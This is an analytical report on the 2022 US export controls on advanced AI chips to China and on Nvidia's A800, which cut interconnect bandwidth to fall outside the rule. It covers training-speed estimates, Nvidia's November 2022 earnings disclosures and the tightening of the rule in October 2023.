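# Nvidia's November 2022 quarterly filing and the A800 chip for China

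## The October 2022 export rule and its two-part test

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The rule chiefly affected processors made by the American company Nvidia. When Nvidia reported its first quarterly results under the rule in November, it was already selling Chinese customers a modified chip, the A800, that fell just outside the rule. A year later the US government rewrote the rule to stop those sales.

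### Nvidia's data center processors

The chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia first sold them for video games, but they also suit AI because they do many multiplications and additions at once. Companies use the data center versions, installed in racks of servers, to train AI models (setting a model's internal numbers by running large amounts of data through it) and then to run the finished models for users. In 2022 Nvidia's main data center GPU was the A100, on sale since 2020. Its successor, the H100, had not yet reached customers.

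A single A100 would take too long to train a large model, so developers split the job among many processors. Each processor takes a share of the data or of the model, and they exchange intermediate results at every step. If the connections between them are slow, the chips sit idle. Nvidia (2020) told buyers of its A100 servers that work spread over several GPUs needs "extremely fast movement of data". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding its memory, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Most of the A100's interconnect bandwidth comes from NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between its processors. NVLink runs at 600 GB/s, almost ten times the rate of PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a server.

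Some Chinese companies already owned large numbers of advanced chips when the controls arrived. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Only four other companies in China owned as many. Leading American training runs later grew to about 100,000 GPUs, the figure that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives for xAI's site in Memphis.

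### The letter of 26 August 2022

Nvidia learned of the first restriction through a private notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a public list of sensitive goods. Exporters need a government licence to ship a listed item to any country specified for that item. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022), BIS rarely uses these "is informed" letters, which it sends to notify a company that certain exports now need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military will end up using them.

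On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100, the forthcoming H100, or systems containing either chip to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 31 August, that up to $400 million of sales were at risk, and that Nvidia's rival AMD reported new restrictions the same evening.

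The letter also required a licence for any future Nvidia chip achieving "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance" at or above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", according to Nvidia's 10-Q for the three months to 31 July 2022. (A 10-Q is the quarterly report, with unaudited accounts and updated risks, that a listed US company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. I/O is input and output, here the traffic between chips.) Because the requirement applied only to chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia knew six weeks before the public rule that a chip could match the A100 in arithmetic and still need no licence if its connections to other chips were slower.

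That largely explains how a replacement could be ready so early. In the same 10-Q, Nvidia said it was talking to customers in China and trying to meet their orders with products the new requirement didn't cover. It didn't name the products, and the description could fit older processors as well as a new one. But the company had a motive to develop a replacement and a head start, and it knew at least roughly what the limits were.

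A letter binds only the company that receives it. Firms that built A100s into computers had received no letters, and one of them pointed this out in a question to BIS that October. BIS declined to discuss individual letters and answered that the new public rule now applied.

### The public rule and its purpose

BIS made the rule public on 7 October 2022 and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, six days later. Its provisions took effect in stages. The provision relevant here, a new control list entry numbered 3A090, applied from 21 October. Other parts covered chipmaking equipment, supercomputers and 28 Chinese organisations already under restrictions.

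The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing to modernise its armed forces. It listed faster military planning, autonomous weapons systems, signals intelligence, the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. The rule was also part of a broader change in strategy. In the *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* on 13 October, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler (2022), the official in charge, said the United States had previously been content to stay some distance ahead of its competitors in technologies such as advanced chips. It would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the aim as hindering China from developing or running AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips working together.

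The licence requirement for chips covered by 3A090 came close to a ban, because BIS announced that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS also extended the requirement to chips made outside the United States with American technology or software, so an exporter could not avoid it by shipping from a foreign factory.

### How the test works

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions together:

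- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more, adding up traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory (the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off); and
- a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The exception for memory is necessary because a processor reads its own memory far faster than it exchanges data with other processors. The A100 reads its memory at more than 1,500 GB/s, so without the exception it would exceed the rule's bandwidth threshold even if it had no link to another processor.

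The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS later named this measure total processing performance. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can often do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip offers several kinds of arithmetic, the highest score counts. BIS uses the theoretical maximum speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure.

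For the A100, the brochure is the datasheet Nvidia (2021) published the year before the rule. The scores for four of the chip's arithmetic types are as follows.

| Type of operation | Trillions per second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating point (tensor cores) | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 32 | 624 |

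Nvidia also advertised 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Using that figure would double the score to 9,984, but BIS excluded sparse figures. The A100's score is therefore 4,992, which is 4 percent over the threshold. For the other condition, NVLink alone supplies 600 GB/s, which is exactly the limit, and PCIe adds another 64 GB/s.

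BIS evidently set the thresholds to cover the A100 with little margin. A chip needed a licence under 3A090 only if it met both conditions, so an A100 with about 4 percent less computing speed would not have needed one, and neither would an A100 with its full computing speed and about 10 percent less interconnect bandwidth. For the A800, Nvidia reduced the interconnect bandwidth, and by more than the rule required.

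A chip outside 3A090 could still be controlled. Kendler described a separate requirement for chips and other items bound for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. By the datasheet's figures, about 5,100 A100s would reach that speed. This requirement depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans, whereas 3A090 applied to the chip regardless of the buyer.

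### "Have or are programmable to have"

The bandwidth condition covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" 600 GB/s. The natural reading is that a reversible limit does not exempt a chip. If a seller used a software setting to hold an ordinary A100's links to half speed, the chip would still need a licence, because a buyer who could undo the setting would have a full A100. On the same reading, a permanent hardware change would take the chip outside the condition, because programming could not restore the lost speed.

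The words may also have had the more mundane purpose of covering field-programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. BIS listed these devices among the products that 3A090 could cover, and they may have no single transfer rate when they leave the factory. BIS did not define the phrase in its technical notes, so exporters and their lawyers had to judge how hard a limit must be to reverse before it takes a chip out of the entry.

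### Why the conditions were joined

BIS did not explain why 3A090 requires both conditions. The part of the preamble that introduces the entry only describes it. Kendler came closest to giving a reason at her briefing, where she said the restrictions applied only to chips that exceed very high performance thresholds and are "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". She also said the agency had confined its measures to the items of greatest security concern to have the "least possible impact on commercial activity". Later statements added little. The National Law Review does not list the joint test among the topics in BIS's first set of written answers, on 28 October. On 2 November, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2022), Kendler stressed that the rule rested on national security and foreign policy and "not economic considerations". Limiting the effect on commerce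 was therefore presumably a constraint on the rule's scope rather than one of its aims.

A joint test exempts chips with strong arithmetic and slow links, such as a graphics card for a single workstation, and chips with fast links and little arithmetic, such as those that route network traffic. The agency seems to have meant to leave these chips alone, though the documents do not settle it. Neither kind is much use by itself for building a very large training system, so requiring both properties makes sense as a way to single out the parts of one. But the threshold has no gradations, so it treated a chip at 590 GB/s the same as a chip at 60 GB/s.

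BIS almost certainly chose the wording deliberately, since the same rule used "or" in a second, much lower pair of limits, 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. That entry required licences for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China. The agency also left room to revise the rule, asking the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips and taking comments until 12 December.

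Unnamed government sources told CSIS more than two years later that officials knew the rule would block the A100 and H100. The officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia processor from 2017. They had also considered that Nvidia might make a chip for China that stayed within the rule by exceeding only one of its two thresholds, but they assumed this would take the usual several years. According to CSIS, they had missed that Nvidia could alter A100s it had already manufactured. The sources were speaking after the policy had drawn heavy criticism, but their account is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to the government.

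## How the A800 fell outside the rule, and what the change cost its users

The A800 became public through advertisements. Jane Lanhee Lee of Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that at least two large Chinese server makers, Inspur and H3C, were offering machines with the chip. Promotional material for one of the products had earlier listed the A100. Nvidia confirmed the chip in response to Reuters on 7 November 2022, exactly one month after BIS made its rule public.

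Nvidia described the A800 as "another alternative product" to the A100 for customers in China. It said that production had begun "in Q3", that the chip met the export rule and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, wording close to the rule's "programmable to have". Nvidia didn't explain in its statement how it had slowed the links or what would stop a buyer from restoring them, so in November 2022 the public had only the company's word that the limit was permanent. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

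The production date is ambiguous because the calendar third quarter ended on 30 September, a week before the public rule, while Nvidia's fiscal third quarter ran to 30 October. Production could plausibly have started before the rule, since Nvidia already knew from the August letter roughly where the limits lay. TechNode later noted that the Chinese outlet Caixin had also reported in late September that Nvidia was considering alternatives that would "fulfill most of the needs in China".

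### What Nvidia changed

According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a product guide from the Chinese server maker, the speed of NVLink is the "only difference" between the A800 and the A100. The figures below, from Lenovo for the A800 and Nvidia for the A100, are for the 80 GB versions that mount on a server's GPU board.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 |
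| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 624 | 624 |
| Processing score under the rule | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2,039 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s |
| NVLink | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| PCIe | 64 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth (NVLink plus PCIe) | 664 GB/s | 464 GB/s |

The A800 kept the A100's score but no longer met the bandwidth condition, so it needed no licence under 3A090.

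PCIe also counts towards that condition, and including it brings the A800 to 464 GB/s, 23 percent below the limit of 600. The A100 has up to 12 NVLink connections, according to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021), which works out at 50 GB/s each. The A800's NVLink speed equals that of eight connections. Nvidia could have cut less, since ten connections plus PCIe would have come to 564 GB/s, still inside the limit, while eleven would have exceeded it at 614. The margin may have been a precaution against disputes over how to count, though Nvidia gave no reason in its statement.

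Some press accounts overstated the change. TweakTown's *Performance for NVIDIA's cutdown A800 GPU for the Chinese market revealed* put the chip at roughly 70 percent of the A100's speed and linked this to a limit on processing power. The specifications contradict both points. The figure may come from confusion with NVLink, which runs at two thirds of its speed on the A100. Reuters showed the specifications to Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who more accurately said the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100 GPU".

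### What slower links do to a training step

How much the change slows work down depends on how much time a chip spends sending data over NVLink. For example, a server with eight GPUs might train a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to compute a gradient, a list of suggested changes with one entry per parameter. All eight GPUs need the sum of the eight lists before any of them can update its copy. At 2 bytes per parameter, each list takes up 14 GB.

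GPUs commonly compute this sum by a procedure called ring all-reduce. Each GPU divides its list into eight pieces of 1.75 GB. In each of the first seven rounds, every GPU sends one piece to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own numbers to what it receives. Each GPU then holds one piece of the finished sum. In seven more rounds the finished pieces travel round the ring until every GPU has all eight. Each GPU has by then sent 14 pieces:

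2 × (7/8) × 14 GB = 24.5 GB

For T chips, the factor is 2 × (T − 1)/T, which also appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

The advertised NVLink speeds combine both directions, so a GPU can send at only half the stated rate, 300 GB/s on the A100 and 200 GB/s on the A800. At full speed, the gradient exchange takes 81.7 milliseconds on the A100 and 122.5 on the A800. If the computing takes one second and the GPUs don't compute during the exchange, a step lasts 1.08 seconds on the A100 and 1.12 on the A800, which makes the A800 about 4 percent slower.

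More generally, let f be the share of each step that an A100 spends on NVLink traffic. On the A800 that part takes 1.5 times as long and the rest takes the same time, so the whole step takes (1 − f) + 1.5f = 1 + f/2 times as long. In the example, f is about 7.6 percent, so the step takes about 3.8 percent longer. A job that spends 20 percent of its time on NVLink takes 10 percent longer, and even a job that did nothing else would take only 50 percent longer. A trained model that fits on one chip runs as fast on an A800 as on an A100, because it doesn't use NVLink.

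Developers can often reduce the loss by having each chip send its first gradients while it is still computing the later ones. This overlap is harder to achieve with tensor parallelism, a method for large models in which several GPUs each do part of the arithmetic of every layer and must combine their results before continuing. *FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by researchers at TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes software that carries out much of this communication during computation. On A100s with NVLink, it sped up training by at most 5 percent over Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The software doesn't overlap all the communication, so without it the A100s may have been losing somewhat more than 5 percent of their time. By the general rule, A800s would have run the same job perhaps 3 percent slower.

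### Connections between servers

In these machines, NVLink connects only the GPUs inside one server. Servers exchange data over a separate network, usually InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet, which Nvidia's change to the A800 did not affect. The A100 servers in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) had one 200-gigabit InfiniBand adapter per GPU, which carries 25 GB/s in each direction. The A800's reduced NVLink is still eight times as fast.

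Suppose many such servers train the 7-billion-parameter model together. Each GPU combines gradients within its server as before, and also exchanges its eighth of the sum with its counterparts in the other servers. It sends nearly 3.5 GB over InfiniBand in this exchange, which takes about 140 milliseconds with either chip. A step then takes 1.22 seconds on the A100 and 1.26 on the A800, so the A800's slowdown falls from 3.8 to 3.3 percent.

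Lam told Reuters that the A800's slower links were a clear downgrade for a data center where thousands of chips work together. They are a downgrade, but the relative loss doesn't grow with the number of servers, and in this example it shrinks. However, bigger clusters tend to train bigger models, which depend more on tensor parallelism and therefore on NVLink.

### Training results on the A800

Several Chinese developers published performance figures for their A800s. The usual measure is the useful operations per second that each chip achieves, as a share of its theoretical peak. That peak is 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for both the A800 and the A100.

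*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1,024 A800s. It reports more than 180 trillion operations per second, evidently per chip, which is 58 percent of the peak. The training used tensor parallelism inside each server, which put a load on NVLink. *Skywork* (2023) reports 56.5 percent for another Chinese model, Skywork-13B, in a 39-day run on 512 A800s. Its developers didn't use tensor parallelism, but they gave the model's moderate size as the reason and didn't mention the slower links. A larger model should be a harder test. *FLM-101B* (2023) still reports at least 51.3 percent for a model of about 101 billion parameters, trained on 24 A800 servers with tensor parallelism and two other ways of dividing the work.

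Published results on unaltered A100s are no better. *Democratizing AI* (2025) lists 52 percent of peak speed in a test of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, and 36 percent for a 530-billion-parameter model on 3,360. *ALLaM* (2024) reports that the A100s used to train ALLaM, a model for Arabic and English, each ran at 135 to 167 trillion operations per second, or 43 to 54 percent of peak.

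The comparison can't show that the A800 matched the A100. The first two A100 models were far larger than the Chinese ones, training software had improved by 2023, and none of these developers reported training the same model on both chips. With so many other differences, a loss of 4 percent, or about a day and a half on Skywork's run, couldn't be detected.

Baichuan's figure sets an upper limit on the loss. A chip that averages 58 percent of its peak can have spent at most 42 percent of its time waiting for data. Even if all of that waiting had been for NVLink, an A100 would have saved a third of it, or 14 percent of the total time. The A800 therefore took at most about 16 percent longer on this job than an A100 would have. The true figure must be much lower, because chips fall short of their peak for many other reasons.

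### The H800

Most press estimates in 2023 were about the H800, the Chinese version of the H100, rather than the A800. Nvidia announced the H800 in March of that year. It confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the chip but would not disclose how it differed from the H100. DatacenterDynamics, citing Reuters, at first put the H800's interconnect speed at around 300 GB/s. According to Asia Financial, documents later showed that it was 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

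This was a much deeper cut than the A800's. The rule's limit stayed at 600 GB/s while Nvidia's chips became faster, so Nvidia had to cut more from each new generation. The table compares NVLink speed with arithmetic speed, using H100 figures from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | NVLink (GB/s) | NVLink GB/s per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
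| A100 | 312 | 600 | 1.9 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 1.3 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 0.9 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 0.4 |

Relative to its arithmetic, the A800 has more NVLink bandwidth than an unrestricted H100. Estimates for the H800 will therefore overstate the A800's handicap.

Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) cited industry experts who thought the H800 would take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Naveen Rao, whose company MosaicML helped customers train models on limited hardware, gave the same range for the slowdown and added that there were "ways to get around all this algorithmically". The range is plausible, since the H800 would take 18 percent longer than the H100 in the example with eight GPUs and 14 GB of gradients. The computing would take about 320 milliseconds on either chip, and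 exchanging the gradients would take 54 milliseconds on the H100 and 122.5 on the H800.

The doubled cost is harder to accept. Asia Financial reported an unnamed industry source's example of a chip that takes twice as long as its US counterpart, so that training costs $20 million instead of $10 million. NVLink traffic takes 2.25 times as long on the H800 as on the H100, so the H800 would take twice as long overall only if the H100 spent 80 percent of its time on such traffic. The A800's slower links could never double the time. All these figures were also forecasts, since Nvidia had not yet shipped the H800 in large numbers. Tencent estimated that H800 systems would train its largest model in four days, down from 11 on its existing equipment, which shows how much a new generation of chips was worth to a Chinese buyer even with slower links.

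The most detailed account from a user is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek could use about 160 of the nominal 200 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction. The company avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient at that speed, and gave each server eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapters to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

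They also designed the model to suit the hardware. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model with many specialised blocks, only a few of which process any given token (a word or part of a word). Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. In the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues describe, the 256 experts sit on eight servers, and a token's eight experts could be spread across all eight. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. A GPU sends the token once to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink then distributes it to the right GPUs inside. Managing this traffic took up to 20 of each H800's processing units, leaving them unavailable for computing.

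Not all of this was a response to slower NVLink. The restriction to four servers reduces InfiniBand traffic, which helps because even the H800's NVLink is about four times as fast as one InfiniBand adapter. The same restriction would make sense with an H100, whose NVLink is nine times as fast as the adapter. Zhao and colleagues also report that, for reasons unrelated to link speed, they deployed only a little over 2,000 GPUs on a network designed to connect up to 16,384. They cite "policy and regulatory constraints".

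DeepSeek did not also train V3 on H100s, so its account shows how it adapted to the slower links but not how much time it lost. The account applies only partly to the A800, because the H800 has the same NVLink speed but computes about three times as fast, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for the same amount of data. Tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided, remained practical on the A800. Baichuan used it, and the *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to split layers across groups of four GPUs on a cluster of 896 A800s.

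## What Nvidia told investors in November 2022

Nvidia published its quarterly results on 16 November 2022, nine days after confirming the A800 to Reuters. The results covered the third quarter of fiscal 2023, which ran from 1 August to 30 October and included the August letter, the publication of the rule and the first ten days of licensing under 3A090.

Nvidia described the quarter to investors that day in a press release, a written commentary by its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, and a conference call with analysts. It sent the release and the commentary to the Securities and Exchange Commission as attachments to its *Form 8-K* (2022), a short notice in which it specified that it was furnishing the documents rather than filing them. Furnished documents carry less legal liability than filed ones. The 10-Q for the quarter is a separate document. Nvidia claimed in the commentary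 that other products had made up for most of the lost China sales, and it defended the A800 on the call.

Nvidia mentioned neither China nor the A800 in the press release. In Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, Kress discussed China several times but referred only to "alternative products". On the call, two analysts asked about the A800 by name.

### The August warning and the results

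Nvidia had prepared investors for a worse quarter. When it disclosed the government's letter on 31 August, it warned that about $400 million of the China sales it expected that quarter might need licences. It had forecast total revenue of $5.90 billion, so nearly 7 percent of the forecast was at risk. If Nvidia had lost all of those sales and replaced none, revenue would have been about $5.5 billion.

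It came to $5.93 billion, slightly above the forecast. The table shows Nvidia's figures in millions of dollars, except for the margin.

| | Quarter to 30 October 2022 | Quarter to 31 July 2022 | Quarter to 31 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue | 3,833 | 3,806 | 2,936 |
| Gaming revenue | 1,574 | 2,042 | 3,221 |
| Other revenue | 524 | 856 | 946 |
| Total revenue | 5,931 | 6,704 | 7,103 |
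| Gross margin | 53.6% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| Operating income | 601 | 499 | 2,671 |

Total revenue fell 17 percent from a year earlier because of declines in gaming and in graphics for professional designers, where Nvidia was shipping less so that its partners could sell surplus stock. The export controls had little to do with the drop. Data center revenue, which includes the A100 and the A800, rose 31 percent from a year earlier and 1 percent from the previous quarter. Kress credited the annual growth mainly to American cloud companies and consumer internet firms, and wrote that softness in China had held back quarterly growth.

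Kress wrote that the restrictions had reduced revenue, "with the decline largely offset by sales of alternative products into China". The offset applied only to sales lost because of the restrictions, so total sales to China could still have fallen for other reasons. Kress said on the call that demand there "more broadly remains soft".

The flat data center total cannot confirm the claim either, because it combines all countries and several kinds of product. When BMO analyst Ambrish Srivastava asked whether sales of computing products, excluding networking equipment, had fallen since the previous quarter, Kress said they were about flat. Growth in the United States could have hidden a fall in China, particularly because Nvidia had also begun shipping the H100.

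The results do fit the claim, though. If Nvidia had lost $400 million in sales to the restrictions and replaced none of it, its other sales would have had to exceed the forecast by more than $400 million to produce the revenue it reported. That is possible but unlikely in a quarter when gaming was shrinking and Chinese demand was weak.

### The inventory charge

Nvidia also recorded a charge of $702 million for inventory, "largely relating to lower Data Center demand in China". A company takes such a charge when it no longer expects to sell goods for at least what they cost. About $354 million was for goods Nvidia already held. The other $348 million was for goods it had committed to buy from suppliers but no longer expected to need. Kress told analysts that nearly all of the charge was for the data center business and that "a good portion" was for the A100.

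The charge was larger than the quarter's operating income of $601 million. Its effect is clearest in the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. Nvidia's gross profit was $3,177 million on revenue of $5,931 million, which gives the reported margin of 53.6 percent. Adding back the charge gives:

(3,177 + 702) / 5,931 = 65.4%

Without the charge, the margin is slightly above the 65.2 percent of a year earlier. The quarter also included a one-off gain of about $70 million from warranty costs, and removing that too brings the margin to 64.2 percent. The charge therefore accounts for most or all of the fall from the previous year. It also explains why Nvidia met its revenue forecast but fell far short of its margin forecast of 62.4 percent.

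Nvidia had also taken inventory charges earlier that year. Kress said margin rose from 43.5 percent in the previous quarter mainly because inventory charges were lower. The previous quarter ended on 31 July, almost four weeks before the government's letter, so Nvidia was writing down large amounts of stock before the restrictions existed.

### Steady sales and surplus stock

Nvidia wrote off $702 million because of China, which is odd if alternative products had replaced most of the lost sales. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, raised this on the call, according to the transcript, Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings* (2022). He said that revenue had come in roughly as forecast and that China had sounded like "a net neutral", and he asked whether the charge came from running down A100 stock faster.

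Kress replied that the charge was "not a statement about the current quarter". Nvidia needs two or three quarters to build its products, so it orders parts long before it knows how much customers will buy. The revenue figure covers chips that Nvidia sold between August and October, while the charge depends on how many it expected to sell later.

Suppose a company plans to sell 100 chips a quarter in China and already has 300 in stock or on order for the next three quarters. A new rule stops it from selling its usual chip, but it sells 95 of a substitute, so its revenue hardly changes. If it now expects to sell only 70 a quarter, it needs 210 of the 300 chips. It has to write down the other 90 in the same quarter that it sold the 95 substitutes.

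So the two statements are compatible, but the reason for the lower expectations is less clear. In the commentary, Kress said economic conditions and COVID lockdowns in China were reducing consumer demand for gaming products, but she gave no reason for the fall in data center demand there. On the call, she gave much the same reasons for the charge and did not mention export controls in that answer. China still had strict COVID restrictions in November 2022, so the explanation is credible but limited.

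The write-down suggests that Nvidia expected too few customers for either the A100 or the A800, which supports Kress's account. Another possible cause is that the rule had left Nvidia with A100s it could no longer ship to China, but Nvidia could still sell those elsewhere. It could also have turned them into A800s for Chinese buyers, if the government sources who spoke to CSIS were right that Nvidia could alter finished A100s.

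However, the controls could also have weakened demand for the A800. A Chinese company might have ordered fewer because the links were slower, or postponed a large project for fear that Washington would tighten the rule again. Nvidia might then have seen only smaller orders, with no way to tell how much of the drop was due to the economy. The H100 was probably another factor, since customers outside China had less reason to buy A100s once a much faster chip was on the way. Kress did not cite the H100 as a cause of the charge.

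### The analysts' questions about the A800

Arcuri also asked whether Chinese customers were stockpiling the A800 "while they can still get it", which suggests the analyst already thought the government might later ban the chip. Kress said Nvidia saw no sign of stockpiling. She explained that data center customers usually bought chips for particular projects and did not keep spares.

Srivastava asked whether the A800 went against the spirit of the government's effort to wall off high-performance computing or was going to a different set of customers.

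Huang answered that the limit was in the chip itself and that neither a customer nor an application could reprogram it. The A800 therefore always met the government's "clear test for export control", he said, "in letter and in spirit". This went a little further than the company's statement to Reuters, in which Nvidia had not said that the limit was in the hardware.

Huang's answer is strong on the letter of the rule, but he made no separate argument about its spirit. The permanent limit means a buyer can't turn an A800 back into an A100, whereas Srivastava was concerned that the A800 might be good enough as it was. Neither pursued the matter on the call. Huang could have pointed out that officials had deliberately confined the rule to chips above both thresholds and had said they wanted to limit its effect on trade. Srivastava could have replied that the A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic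 speed.

Huang implied that the A800 was going to existing buyers of the A100 as a substitute, though he did not say so directly. He said Nvidia had worked to make sure that "our business was not affected and our customers were not affected".

He also said that Nvidia had issued its August warning of a possible $400 million loss because it was unsure whether it could get the A800 through its supply chain and to customers in time. If he remembered the sequence correctly, Nvidia was already planning the A800 when it issued the warning on 31 August, more than five weeks before BIS published the rule. Huang was speaking eleven weeks after the warning, when the plan had worked, and may have made it sound more settled than it was. But his account fits Nvidia's August 10-Q and Caixin's September report.

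His explanation also makes it likely that the A800 was an important part of the "alternative products" in the commentary. It may not have been the only one, because Nvidia also had older, less powerful data center chips that needed no licence, and some customers may have taken those while they waited.

### What Nvidia left out

In the commentary and on the call, Nvidia did not give the A800's revenue, number of units or price. It also did not identify the other alternative products or say how much revenue the restrictions had cost before the offset. Nor did it say how much of the $702 million was due to the export controls and how much to the Chinese economy.

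If the restrictions removed no more than the $400 million in sales that Nvidia warned about in August, and alternative products replaced most but not all of that, those products brought in less than $400 million in their first quarter. That upper limit was about a tenth of data center revenue, and the A800's share could have been much smaller. It is a rough limit because Nvidia made the August estimate before it knew how customers would react.

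"Largely" is also imprecise, since it could arguably describe replacing either $220 million or $380 million of a $400 million loss. Nvidia would have lost $180 million of sales in the first case, or 3 percent of its revenue for the quarter, and $20 million in the second. Investors could tell that the controls had not yet hurt Nvidia's sales much, but they could not tell how much the company depended on the A800 to prevent greater damage.

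Nvidia reports revenue by market and, like many companies, does not disclose sales of individual products. The omission matters more for the A800 than for most of its chips because A800 sales depended on a rule that BIS was still taking comments on and could change at any time. The A800's share of revenue therefore indicated how exposed Nvidia was to the next rule.

### Sales and orders up to October 2023

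Nvidia forecast revenue of about $6.00 billion for the following quarter, and Kress expected continued weakness in China to offset early H100 shipments. In February, Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $6.05 billion for that quarter, up 2 percent from the previous one.

Demand then rose much faster than Nvidia had expected when it took the charge. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the November call, and companies around the world began buying chips to build similar systems. Nvidia (2023) reported record data center revenue of $4.28 billion for the quarter to 30 April. It forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, up 53 percent from $7.19 billion.

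This makes the November charge look too large in hindsight. Under American accounting rules, a company can't reverse an inventory write-down when demand recovers, but if it later sells the goods, it records a larger profit on them. Nvidia may therefore have earned higher margins later by selling some of the A100s it had written down, whether as A100s or as A800s.

The later totals don't show how many A800s Nvidia sold, because they combine all data center products in all countries. After Nvidia introduced the H800 in March 2023, it also had at least two China-specific chips on sale. The clusters that trained the Baichuan and Skywork models show that Chinese developers bought the A800 in large numbers, but a few published training runs aren't enough to estimate total sales.

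Orders give a better idea of the scale, though they again include chips other than the A800. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 1 November 2023 that new American rules could cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders for advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders early. Spread evenly over 2024, $5 billion would be $1.25 billion a quarter, about three times the amount in the August 2022 warning.

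Chinese customers were by then ordering well ahead. Buyers everywhere had reason to order early when chips were scarce, and Chinese companies had another reason because the government might stop the sales. The early orders may look like the stockpiling that Arcuri had asked about, but they do not show that Kress was wrong in November 2022, since the surge in AI spending came after her answer.

The US government restricted the A800 in October 2023. BIS announced new licence requirements on 17 October that were due to apply 30 days later, which would have given Nvidia until mid-November to keep shipping. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to data center chips with a processing score of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This included the A800, which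 scored 4,992, 50 weeks after Nvidia first confirmed the chip's existence. In Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* (2023), published that November, Kress listed the A800 among the products that now needed a licence.

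## How the A800 shaped the October 2023 rule and later controls

On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the two-part test under which the A800 had needed no license. In the preamble to the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS explained that it had spent the year studying how well the first rule worked, using press reports, public comments and intelligence. It had learned that some chips the 2022 rule did not control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did.

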